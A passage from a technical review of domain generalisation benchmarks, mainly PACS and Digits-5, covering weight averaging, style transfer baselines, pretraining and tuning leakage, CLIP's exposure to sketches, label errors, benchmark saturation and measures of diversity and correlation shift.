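2. Start averaging when this loss stops falling.
3. Include the weights from every training step in the average.
4. Stop when the loss has clearly risen again. On PACS, the threshold is 30% above its level at the start of averaging.

Averaging the weights produces a single network, which scored 88.1 ± 0.1 on PACS, compared with DomainBed's 85.5 ± 0.2 for ERM. The 2.6-point difference is more than ten times its standard error, so variation between repeats can't explain it.

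Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's gain to flat minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. A change of domain alters how the loss depends on the weights, and the loss should rise less for a network in the middle of a flat region. They measured the flatness around the networks they compared, and SWAD's networks were in the flattest regions.

Their other results fit this explanation less well. SAM, a training method designed to find flat minima, scored 85.5% in a comparison where ERM scored 85.3% and SWAD 87.1%. Adding SAM to SWAD also lowered its main PACS result from 88.1% to 87.1%. Averaging may help for another reason, such as cancelling random errors from individual steps. In the same comparison, averaging about 11 checkpoints from the last 1,000 steps reached 86.5%, two thirds of SWAD's gain over ERM.

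SWAD uses domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain into every training batch. It also raises accuracy on ImageNet, from 76.5% to 77.0%. Adding CORAL, which compares domains, raises SWAD's PACS score only from 88.1% to 88.3%. The clearest gain over ERM therefore comes from a general improvement in training, much like the earlier gains from larger networks and altered images.

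Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, describe two later methods that extended the idea. DiWA averages the weights of several networks from independent training runs with different hyperparameters. Model Ratatouille starts those runs from networks already trained on different auxiliary tasks.

Cha and colleagues mostly followed DomainBed's protocol but searched fewer hyperparameters to save computation. Their own run of ERM got 84.2% on PACS, 1.3 points below DomainBed's figure, so SWAD leads their ERM by 3.9 points and DomainBed's by 2.6. On the larger dataset DomainNet, they also trained for three times as many steps, which raised ERM from 40.9% to 44.0%. Longer training therefore accounts for more than half of SWAD's apparent 5.6-point lead over DomainBed's ERM on that dataset.

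Papers that cite the DomainBed protocol still differ in how much they tune. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) keeps the protocol's 20 hyperparameter draws and three repeats, or 240 runs for a dataset with four domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) follows Cha and colleagues in fixing the learning rate and batch size, and searches mainly over its method's penalty strengths. A reader comparing two such scores needs to know whether both methods and the baseline were tuned equally.

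Some papers report more than one kind of spread. *DGSAM* (2025) gives two standard deviations, one over repeated trials and one over the test domains, and uses the second to measure robustness to the choice of domain. On PACS, the second mostly reflects how easy photos are to recognise. It is about eight points for DomainBed's ERM, and it would shrink if the network became worse at recognising photos.

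### Rival methods with a stronger baseline

Several domain generalisation methods do beat ERM when everyone uses simple flips and crops. Cappio Borlino and colleagues asked whether they still do when ERM and its rivals both train on more varied images. Like Somavarapu and colleagues, they used style transfer, which works on the internal features of a network. Write f_c for the features of the image to be redrawn and f_s for those of the image that supplies the style. The new features are

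σ(f_s) · (f_c − μ(f_c)) / σ(f_c) + μ(f_s)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, computed separately for each feature channel. A second network turns the result back into an image. The spatial pattern still comes from the first image, but the overall statistics that carry much of the texture and colour now come from the second. Cappio Borlino and colleagues trained the style-transfer network on the training domains only and took each style from another image in the same batch.

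They compared ERM with four methods. Rotation adds the task of recognising how far an image has been turned. MMLD groups images by style and makes the groups' features alike. Epi-FCR trains each part of a network alongside a partner that is poorly suited to the current domain. DDAIG generates images that fool a classifier of domains. These are the PACS averages:

| Method | AlexNet, flips and crops (%) | AlexNet, style transfer (%) | ResNet-18, flips and crops (%) | ResNet-18, style transfer (%) |
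|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.80 | 77.31 | 78.50 | 84.32 |
| Rotation | 72.39 | 77.59 | 80.64 | 83.75 |
| MMLD | 74.38 | 76.29 | 81.83 | 82.69 |
| Epi-FCR | 72.03 | 72.53 | 81.50 | 82.15 |
| DDAIG | 68.89 | 74.79 | 79.68 | 83.63 |

With ResNet-18 and simple alterations, all four methods beat ERM, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Style transfer raises every method's score, but it raises ERM's more than almost any other. With style transfer on ResNet-18, all four methods score lower than ERM, and MMLD drops from best to second worst of the five, counting ERM. With AlexNet, only Rotation still beats ERM, and its 0.3-point lead is much smaller than the variation between runs.

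A plausible explanation is that the rival methods and style transfer fix the same weakness, a reliance on texture and colour, so using both adds little. Most of ERM's gain came from sketches, where its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.6% with ResNet-18, while its accuracy on photos fell by about one percentage point.

The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the rival methods. Cappio Borlino and colleagues kept the training settings from the original papers, and retuning them for the altered images might restore some of the lost advantage. Style transfer also mixes the domains, which is a problem for a method such as Epi-FCR that needs to keep them separate. These points could explain why the rivals fall below ERM, but they give no reason to think the rivals would regain their full original leads.

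Style transfer improved ERM's accuracy on PACS but barely changed it on VLCS, where all four domains consist of photos (72.3% with style transfer, 72.5% without). It helped on PACS because the domains there differ mainly in style, which an experimenter knows before training begins.

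## Whether the held-out domain is really unseen

A leave-one-domain-out test on PACS excludes one style from the experimenter's own training run. The network may still have seen that style in pretraining, the earlier training on other images that sets its starting weights. Researchers may also choose a method's settings by how well they work on the held-out images. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat both as leaks of test data and try to measure them.

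### What an ImageNet backbone contributes

Most PACS experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training images, nearly all of them photos. When photos are the held-out domain, the network has therefore already trained on many labelled photos, often of the same kinds of object. For example, PACS includes dogs and giraffes, and ImageNet has classes for more than a hundred dog breeds but none for giraffes.

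Yu and colleagues used ERM to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS in two ways. Linear probing trains only the final layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, while full fine-tuning updates every layer. They also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID).

| Held-out domain | FID from ImageNet | Final layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
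|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 103.8 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Art painting | 128.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Cartoon | 148.5 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| Sketch | 209.7 | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| Average | | 67.3 | 85.3 |

Adjusting the ImageNet features to the three training domains did not improve accuracy on held-out photos over leaving the features frozen, but it raised accuracy on held-out sketches by 31 points. The photo score, which is a quarter of the PACS average, therefore mostly measures what the network learned from ImageNet, while the sketch score depends heavily on the three training domains.

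Yu and colleagues treat any win for linear probing over full fine-tuning as a sign of leakage, but this criterion is unreliable. They found such wins on other datasets too, including OfficeHome (65 classes of everyday objects in four styles), where linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. A vision transformer, also pretrained with labels, scored 88.6% on PACS photos with only its final layer trained and 98.6% with full fine-tuning. By this criterion it has no leak, even though its pretraining was of the same kind. Which approach wins also depends on how well a linear classifier can use the frozen features and on how much fine-tuning damages them. The frozen ResNet-50's high accuracy on photos is better evidence of leakage.

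One proposed remedy is self-supervised pretraining, which uses ImageNet's images without the labels. MoCo-v2, for example, trains a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. After full fine-tuning on PACS, a ResNet-50 pretrained this way averaged 84.1%, only 1.2 points below the version pretrained with labels, and it still scored 95.4% on photos. Because the pretraining still includes ImageNet's photos, a held-out photo domain is no more unseen than before.

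Training from random weights would remove both, but PACS is too small for it. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) tried this with a ResNet-50 in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* and got 36.3% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing.

Changing the pretraining also changed the ranking of the ten methods that Yu and colleagues compared. On PACS, SWAD came first with both labelled pretraining and MoCo-v2, but RSC rose from sixth with labelled pretraining to second with MoCo-v2, while SagNet, which trains a network to rely less on style, fell from second to joint last. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 between the two versions of DomainBed. The new runs also used a smaller hyperparameter search, and several of the new scores have an uncertainty of more than a point.

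Yu and colleagues prefer the self-supervised rankings because they agree better with rankings of networks trained from random weights on two larger datasets. The correlations are 0.58 and 0.60 for two kinds of self-supervised pretraining and 0.26 for labelled pretraining. These correlations are weak support for that preference, because with ten methods a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

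### Tuning that draws on the held-out domain

Oracle selection, which chooses models using labelled images from the held-out domain, raised ERM's PACS average by 1.4 points in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues argue that results obtained without formally using oracle selection can still gain some of this advantage. A researcher can narrow DomainBed's hyperparameter ranges beforehand to values already known to do well on the test domains.

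One proposal is to test each trained network on several held-out domains at once, because it is harder to tune one network for all of them. Suppose an experimenter trains two networks on photos and paintings. One scores 80% on sketches and 76% on cartoons, and the other scores 77% and 79%. Picking the better network separately for each test domain gives an average of 79.5%. If the experimenter has to use the same network for both domains, the average is 78% with either one.

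To test the idea, Yu and colleagues used DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photos in which the setting changes, for example from grass to water. Each dataset has six domains. They trained on three, tested on the other three, and then swapped the two groups. The leak is accuracy with oracle selection minus accuracy with training-domain validation.

| Test domains | Leak, chosen for one domain at a time (points) | Leak, chosen for all three together (points) |
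|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Joint testing reduced the leak in all four cases, by 35% to 79%, but did not remove it. The proposal suits PACS less well, because holding out two of its four domains leaves only two for training. Yu and colleagues themselves kept the usual single held-out domain for PACS.

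Recent papers show how easily information about the test domain can influence tuning. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose two penalty strengths by validation accuracy on PACS and used them for every dataset and backbone. This is stricter than retuning for each dataset, but on PACS, the validation images include sketches in the three runs that hold out another domain. If the choice was based on all four runs, labelled sketches helped set the penalties for the sketch test. The effect is probably small, because the search covered only 16 combinations.

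Gan and Wei (2026) describe in *SHED* how information about the held-out domain can leak through text. To remove style, their method subtracts a domain's average features from the features of each image in it. The average for the test domain is unknown, so the method estimates it from text descriptions of many styles, which may include the name of the held-out style. When Gan and Wei included the true style names on DomainNet, overall accuracy improved by less than 0.1 points, so the leak hardly matters there.

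### Sketches and paintings in web-scale data

An ImageNet backbone has trained on few drawings, but CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has trained on many. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million web images and their captions. Training gives each image and its caption similar embeddings, or feature vectors. To classify a picture with no further training, CLIP embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a horse" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Many recent domain generalisation methods start from CLIP.

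CLIP recognises drawings much better than ImageNet networks do, and researchers disagree about why. Any near-copies of the test images in CLIP's training data cannot be the main reason. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are, and models trained on the rest did almost as well.

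Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that this removes particular images but not their style. A training set can lose every near-copy of a test sketch and still contain millions of other sketches. They call this domain contamination and measured it in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions:

1. They removed duplicates, which left about 200 million images.
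2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A natural image keeps fine texture. A rendition, such as a sketch or painting, has flat or simplified texture.
3. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a class belonged to it.
4. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection.

| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict threshold (%) | Renditions, default threshold (%) |
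|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| LAION without duplicates | 200 million | 7.90 | 13.86 |
| The same, without near-copies of test images | 187 million | 6.40 | 11.83 |

By the strict count, LAION contains at least 16 million renditions, and 12 million remain after near-copies are removed. Even ImageNet contains at least 5,000, more than the number of sketches in PACS. A held-out sketch domain is therefore not strictly new to a network trained on ImageNet either, although renditions are at least ten times rarer in ImageNet than in LAION.

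Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models on 57 million natural images alone, and these models did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on mixed web data. The experiment changes the training data directly, so it is good evidence that much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings comes from training on drawings. The test sets were built from ImageNet classes and DomainNet, not PACS, but the styles are much the same.

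### The alignment score

Teterwak and colleagues looked at individual test images instead. They wanted to know which images a CLIP-based method gets right after fine-tuning on the training domains, and whether this is predictable from the pretrained model. For an image I and its correct label text T, they define the alignment score as the cosine similarity of the two embeddings before fine-tuning:

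score(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

Here f is the image network and g is the text network, both from an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. The score measures only how similar the image is to its own label, so an image with a low score can still be classified correctly. For example, a picture of a horse with a score of 0.20 is classified correctly if its similarity to every other label is below 0.20.

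They divided the test images at three thresholds:

- **Below 0.15:** discarded, because too many labels are wrong.
- **0.15 to 0.21:** poorly aligned. Teterwak and colleagues call these images "out-of-pretraining".
- **0.21 to 0.40:** well aligned, or "in-pretraining".
- **Above 0.40:** discarded, because the label often appears as written text in the picture, and CLIP can read.

They chose 0.21 by eye, as the point where accuracy begins to rise sharply. Training still used all the images of the training domains. The PACS results were:

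| Model | All images (%) | Well aligned (%) | Poorly aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 97.0 | 98.5 | 81.4 |
| ERM fine-tuning | 85.2 | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| MIRO + MPA | 97.2 | 98.1 | 87.8 |
| Target-trained ceiling | 97.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 |

MIRO penalises features that drift from the pretrained ones, and MPA averages the network's weights over training. Combining them gave the highest PACS average of any method tested. The ceiling is the accuracy of a network trained on 80% of the images from all four domains and tested on the rest. It is not a true upper limit, because the untuned model scores above it on well-aligned images.

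The score does not measure whether poorly aligned images are unlike anything in LAION, although the names "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" suggest that they are. Images of people dominate the poorly aligned part of PACS. One reason could be that a caption is more likely to include "woman" or "guitarist" than "person".

Teterwak and colleagues draw two conclusions that are too strong for PACS: that a method does well if and only if alignment is high, and that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features. On the poorly aligned images, the best method gains 6.4 points over the untuned model, more than half the distance to the ceiling. Part of the remaining gap comes from the difficulty of the images, because the ceiling is also five points lower on these images than on the well-aligned ones.

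Their argument is stronger for Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photos from camera traps. The untuned model scores 33.2% on these photos and the best method 58.5%, against a ceiling of 92.4%. But even on the well-aligned photos the best method scores only 63.5%, against a ceiling of 93.4%, so high alignment is not sufficient for high accuracy on this dataset.

### Wrong labels in PACS

Teterwak and colleagues found the label errors by checking a sample of images in each range of scores. In PACS, 46% of the sampled images with scores between 0.05 and 0.10 had wrong labels. The share was 5% for scores between 0.10 and 0.15, and zero for scores between 0.15 and 0.20.

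They discarded every image below 0.15, about 305 images or 3.05% of PACS. Between 15 and 140 of these have wrong labels, depending on how they divide between the two lowest ranges. The rest, at least 165 images, are correctly labelled and probably hard. Discarding both groups makes the cleaned benchmark easier as well as more accurately labelled.

A hundred wrong labels would be 1% of PACS. That would have mattered little when the best methods misclassified 15% of the images, but it would matter now that they misclassify about 3%.

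### Is exposure or alignment the better explanation?

Teterwak and colleagues compared how well alignment and exposure to similar images predict accuracy. For each test image, they found the most similar image in LAION. Some PACS images had exact duplicates there, and the held-out domains were closer to their nearest LAION images than to the PACS training domains. But similarity to LAION images predicted accuracy only weakly. When they split PACS by similarity, accuracy was 97.2% on the more similar images and 95.6% on the others. Splitting by alignment gave a larger gap, with 98.1% on the better-aligned images and 87.8% on the others.

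This need not contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who attribute much of CLIP's success to exposure. They removed a whole style from the training data, whereas Teterwak and colleagues compared images within one fixed model whose training data already included all the PACS styles. If LAION contains very similar images for almost every PACS image, the remaining differences in similarity cannot explain much, even if exposure to the style was essential.

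Alignment is itself a result of pretraining, not a rival cause. Training on captioned sketches of elephants presumably brings the embeddings of such sketches close to that of the word "elephant". Teterwak and colleagues state that they make no assumption about how alignment arises. A direct test would measure the alignment of PACS sketches in a CLIP model trained only on natural images. If exposure produces alignment, both the alignment scores and the accuracy should be lower than for ordinary CLIP.

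### Why fine-tuning can lower accuracy

Teterwak and colleagues found that ERM fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on PACS from 97.0% to 85.2%, so extra labelled examples of the same seven classes made the model worse on the held-out style.

Part of the explanation lies in the final layer, which often starts from random weights. Write z for an image's features, W for the final layer's weights, p for the predicted class probabilities and y for the correct label, as a vector with a single 1. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is

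∂ℓ/∂z = Wᵀ(p − y)

If W is random, this pushes the features in directions unrelated to the classes. The final layer then adapts to the altered features of photos, paintings and cartoons, but it can't adapt to those of sketches, which change differently and are absent from training. If W instead starts from CLIP's label embeddings, p is already close to y for most images, and the features hardly need to change.

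Training the final layer first and then the whole network avoids fine-tuning from a random final layer. On PACS this raised accuracy only from 85.2% to 88.4%, so most of the accuracy loss has other causes. One is that fine-tuning teaches the network to use any cue that predicts the class in the three training domains, such as colour, whether or not it works in the fourth.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. Gan and Wei list ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP at 96.1% on PACS and untuned CLIP at 96.2%, a drop of only 0.1 points. They use OpenAI's original CLIP, freeze the text network and use its label embeddings as the classifier. The learning rate may matter too. Lyou and colleagues use a learning rate for CLIP that is fifty times smaller than the one Teterwak and colleagues used. The 12-point loss therefore reflects one way of running ERM, and a method that beats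 this baseline by ten points may only have avoided most of that loss.

Many newer methods are designed to avoid it. CLIPood, for instance, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) first learn a separate text prompt for each training domain, which changes less than 1% of the model's parameters, and then use these prompts to guide how they fine-tune the image network.

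Even careful fine-tuning loses some correct answers. Teterwak and colleagues counted how CLIPood's answers on PACS differed from those of the untuned model:

| Images | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Well aligned (8,621) | 70 | 179 |
| Poorly aligned (1,065) | 62 | 15 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the poorly aligned images but reduced it on the well-aligned ones, for a net loss of 62 correct answers. The improvement doesn't show in the PACS average because there are eight times as many well-aligned images.

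### What saturation does to a ranking

A benchmark is saturated when the best methods are so close to the highest achievable score that it can no longer separate them. PACS has reached this point for CLIP-based methods. These are scores from 2026:

| Source | Pretrained network | Further training | PACS average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Wei | CLIP | none | 96.2 |
| Gan and Wei | CLIP | ERM | 96.1 |
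| Gan and Wei | CLIP | SHED | 97.6 |
| Lyou and colleagues | CLIP | final layer only | 97.2 |
| Lyou and colleagues | CLIP | their method | 98.5 |
| Lyou and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | their method | 96.9 |
| Lyou and colleagues | RegNetY, Instagram images | their method | 99.7 |

Lyou and colleagues list nine rival methods that start from CLIP. Only two of them beat training the final layer alone, and by at most 0.3 points, so this comparison shows little benefit from a decade of work on domain generalisation.

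Near the ceiling, the differences between methods shrink faster than the sampling error. The sampling error of a PACS score is about 0.4 points at an average of about 85% and about 0.2 points at 97%. Over the same range, the distance from the ceiling falls from 12 points for ERM to almost nothing for the best methods. A lead of 0.2 points corresponds to about 20 images, which may be fewer than the number with wrong labels. At 99.7%, a network misclassifies only about 30 images, so either PACS has few wrong labels or the network has learned to reproduce some of them.

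The ranking of methods also changes with a CLIP backbone. In the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, the top methods all keep the network close to its pretrained state. CORAL, which led the original nine methods in DomainBed with an ImageNet backbone, came last with 83.2%. Staying close to the pretrained state works well on PACS because the untuned model is nearly perfect there, but it is not enough on Terra Incognita, where that model gets two thirds of the photos wrong.

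Web data cannot be the only cause of saturation, because the 96.9% in the table comes from a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Lyou and colleagues trained its features to match fixed CLIP text embeddings of the class names, with penalties that keep the features of each class close together. Replacing the text embeddings with fixed random vectors still gave 95.5%, so the language information in CLIP's embeddings contributed little. The next best method they list for this backbone scored 89.4%.

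Comparisons with Lyou and colleagues' baselines need some care. They list final-layer training of an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 86.2%, while Yu and colleagues got 67.3% for what appears to be the same procedure. Two of their baselines also have identical scores on four datasets for ResNet-50 and for a larger network, RegNetY pretrained on ImageNet, which is probably a copying error. Lyou and colleagues write that leakage in the benchmarks currently obscures true gains in generalisation. With DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, their method reached 97.7%, compared with 95.8% for training the final layer alone.

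### Should strong pretraining count?

There is a good case for allowing pretraining data that includes the held-out domain. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches has no reason to avoid a model because its training data included sketches. Untuned CLIP gets about 97% on PACS, and until very recently no method had achieved that by starting from ImageNet and comparing three training domains. In practice, engineers make models robust by training them on large and varied data, so a benchmark that excluded such data would test systems that nobody intends to use.

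Yu and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend the strongest available weights when the aim is high test accuracy, and note that training from random weights would leave a large gap between evaluation and use. They object when the aim is to compare how well fine-tuning methods carry knowledge from the training domains to a new one, because a backbone that already recognises the new domain interferes with the comparison.

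The defence also applies only to shifts that the pretraining data cover. Sketches, cartoons and paintings are common on the web, unlike night-time photos of a bobcat from a fixed camera. A PACS score of 97% is good evidence that CLIP can handle sketches, but weak evidence that it can handle a kind of image missing from its training data.

Reporting three accuracies for the same backbone would serve both aims: without fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on the training domains, and after training on the target domain, which gives a ceiling. In the results of Teterwak and colleagues, fine-tuning with the best methods adds almost nothing on PACS, but on Terra Incognita it adds 25 points and still leaves accuracy 34 points below the ceiling.

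### Digits-5 without pretraining

Digits-5 mostly avoids the pretraining leak. The images are small and plentiful, so experimenters usually train a small network from random weights, as Peng and colleagues did. When house numbers are held out, such a network can learn to read them only from the other four collections. The tuning leak remains, and some of the collections are closely related.

Some digit shifts are also weak tests because an experimenter can imitate them. Yu and colleagues left Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST out of their comparison because simple changes to the training images, such as rotating them, would make these tests easy to solve. MNIST-M has the same problem, since anyone who knows how Ganin and Lempitsky made it can blend the training digits into photographs and reproduce the held-out domain almost exactly. USPS and SVHN are harder to imitate because their digits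 come from real mail and street scenes.

Web-scale pretraining helps less with handwritten digits than with drawings. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues reported that their model CLIP, without fine-tuning, read 88% of MNIST digits correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. They found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training data. Peng and colleagues' small network, trained on the other four digit collections, got 92.3% on MNIST.

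## Which kinds of shift the two benchmarks contain

PACS mainly tests how a network copes when clues it learned in training are missing from the test images, and Digits-5 probably does too. For example, a network that has learned to recognise giraffes by their coat pattern loses that clue when the test images are sketches. In other kinds of shift, the clue is still present but becomes misleading. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network trained on cows in green pasture and camels on desert sand, which may then take any animal on grass for a cow. A method that helps with missing clues may not help with misleading ones.

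### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In *OoD-Bench* (2021), Ye, Li and colleagues define a measure for each problem. They divide an image's features into those that determine its label, such as the shape of a digit, and those that don't, such as its colour. Let z be a value of the second kind, for example "red", and let p(z) and q(z) be how common it is in the training and test images. Call S the collection of values that occur in only one of the two sets of images, and T the collection of values that occur in both. Then

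diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. Diversity shift is 1 if, for example, every training image is in colour and every test image is black and white. Correlation shift compares the labels that go with the same feature value in the training and test sets, and its square-root term gives little weight to values that are rare in either set. Researchers still use the distinction, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

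Correlation shift can occur without a change in P(Y|X). If annotators always label by shape, a red 7 is labelled 7 in every domain. The proportion of 7s that are red differs between domains, which is a change in P(X). The label becomes harder to predict only for a network that uses colour alone.

Colored MNIST is the standard example of correlation shift. It has two classes, low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9), and each image is red or green. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) calls its three domains +90%, +80% and −90%. Colour agrees with the class in 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A quarter of the labels are also flipped at random, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly scores 75% in every domain. Classifying by colour alone is more accurate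 than this in the first two domains, but gives the wrong answer for 90% of the images in the third.

### Estimating the two shifts

The features of a photo or a sketch do not come as a list, so Ye and colleagues let a network find them:

1. Train a network to tell whether an image comes from the training or the test domains. Give it the class label as well as the image, so that it can detect a change in how features relate to labels. Sample the images so that every class is equally common.
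2. Use eight numbers that this network computes from each image as the features z, and rescale them.
3. Estimate p(z) and q(z) by kernel density estimation, which centres a small bell curve on each image's features and adds the curves up.
4. Draw 10,000 random points from the combined distribution. Where p or q is practically zero (below 10⁻¹²), add the point's contribution to the diversity shift. Where both exceed 5 × 10⁻⁴, add it to the correlation shift.

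They tested the procedure on versions of Colored MNIST in which they controlled the colours, so the exact correlation shift could be calculated from the definition. Colour followed a fixed rule in 10% of the training images, and they varied this share in the test set. When the share in the test set is 90%, for example, each colour covers half of the images in both sets, and the probability of each of the two classes given the colour changes by 0.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.6) = 0.8.

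| Test images that follow the colour rule (%) | Correlation shift by the definition | Estimated correlation shift | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The estimates are somewhat low but follow the true values closely. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, hardly changes. Like the Fréchet distance in the giraffe experiment of Sivaprasad and colleagues, it fails to detect this kind of shift because it doesn't use the labels.

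For existing datasets, Ye and colleagues obtained these values:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

Ye and colleagues arranged NICO and CelebA to have a correlation shift. In their version of NICO, most training photos of animals show forest or grass and most training photos of vehicles show snow or beach, and the test set reverses this. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair. Nearly all the blond people in the training set are women, but half of those in the test set are men.

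PACS clearly belongs with the diversity-shift datasets, but the exact estimate of its shift is unreliable. When Ye and colleagues repeated the estimate with other networks, several results for PACS exceeded 1, the maximum the definition allows, and one reached 2.68.

The zero for correlation shift is also weaker evidence than it looks. The measure compares labels only at feature values that occur in both sets of images, and there are hardly any of these because a network trained to separate sketches from photos can tell them apart almost perfectly. The threshold for overlap is high too, just below the peak density of a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions (about 6.4 × 10⁻⁴). Ye and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Colored MNIST, where adding a new colour to one set lowered the estimated correlation shift although the link between the old colours and the classes had not changed.

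Sampling the classes equally also removes the mild link between style and class caused by the uneven class mix in PACS. From this result, PACS appears to have a very large diversity shift and no correlation shift that this method can detect.

### Does the kind of shift change the ranking?

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets with diversity shift and three with correlation shift. They used the DomainBed search procedure, but with a ResNet-18 for most datasets. On each dataset, a method scores +1 if its accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it is below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table shows seven of the 16 methods. VREx penalises differences in loss between the training domains.

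| Method | PACS (%) | Score, diversity shift | Colored MNIST (%) | Score, correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8 | +2 | 28.6 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | +2 | 50.7 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | +1 | 30.5 | −2 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 0 |
| VREx | 81.8 | −1 | 56.3 | +1 |
| IRM | 81.1 | −1 | 60.2 | 0 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | −1 | 32.5 | +1 |

No method beats ERM on both kinds of shift. Three beat it on diversity shift and two on correlation shift, but all five fall below it on the other kind. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test every method on data with each kind of shift.

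That advice is sensible, but the scores support it only weakly. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so MMD got a full point there for a lead of 0.2 percentage points. The +1 scores of VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where GroupDRO's 32.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues also varied the selection rule, using oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA but training-domain validation for PACS.

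The ranking of methods also changes between datasets with the same kind of shift. Across all 16 methods, the rank correlation between accuracy on PACS and on Colored MNIST is about 0.2. It is about 0.4 between PACS and Terra Incognita, which both have diversity shift, and about −0.2 between PACS and Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals that Ye and colleagues also place in the diversity group. A method's rank on PACS is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on any of these datasets, and the kind of shift explains at most part of the difference. Ye and colleagues write that it is unclear whether datasets with the same kind of shift share a pattern.

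Individual results are more informative than the ranking. IRM, which its designers tested on Colored MNIST, is twice as accurate as ERM on that dataset but slightly less accurate on PACS, so anyone who judged it by PACS alone would miss its one strength. But IRM also scored below ERM on CelebA, and its lead on NICO was within the error bars, so its success on Colored MNIST may not extend to more realistic correlations.

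A small additional test uses ImageNet-V2, a second test set for ImageNet that looks just like the first but has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49. After training on ImageNet, ERM scored 32.4% on it, CORAL 31.9% and SagNet 31.0%, while RSC, the best method on PACS, scored lowest at 28.3%.

### NICO++ and a different measure of label shift

A second pair of measures, from *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict the zero for PACS. One measures covariate shift, a change in P(X), and the other measures concept shift, a change in P(Y|X).

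Their covariate shift is essentially the divergence in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which compares how often two classifiers disagree on the training images with how often they disagree on the test images. Their concept shift compares the rule that assigns labels in the training domains, f_tr, with the rule in the test domains, f_te. These two rules have one disagreement rate on the training images and another on the test images. The smaller rate is the minimum concept shift and the larger rate is the maximum.

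| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, minimum | Concept shift, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

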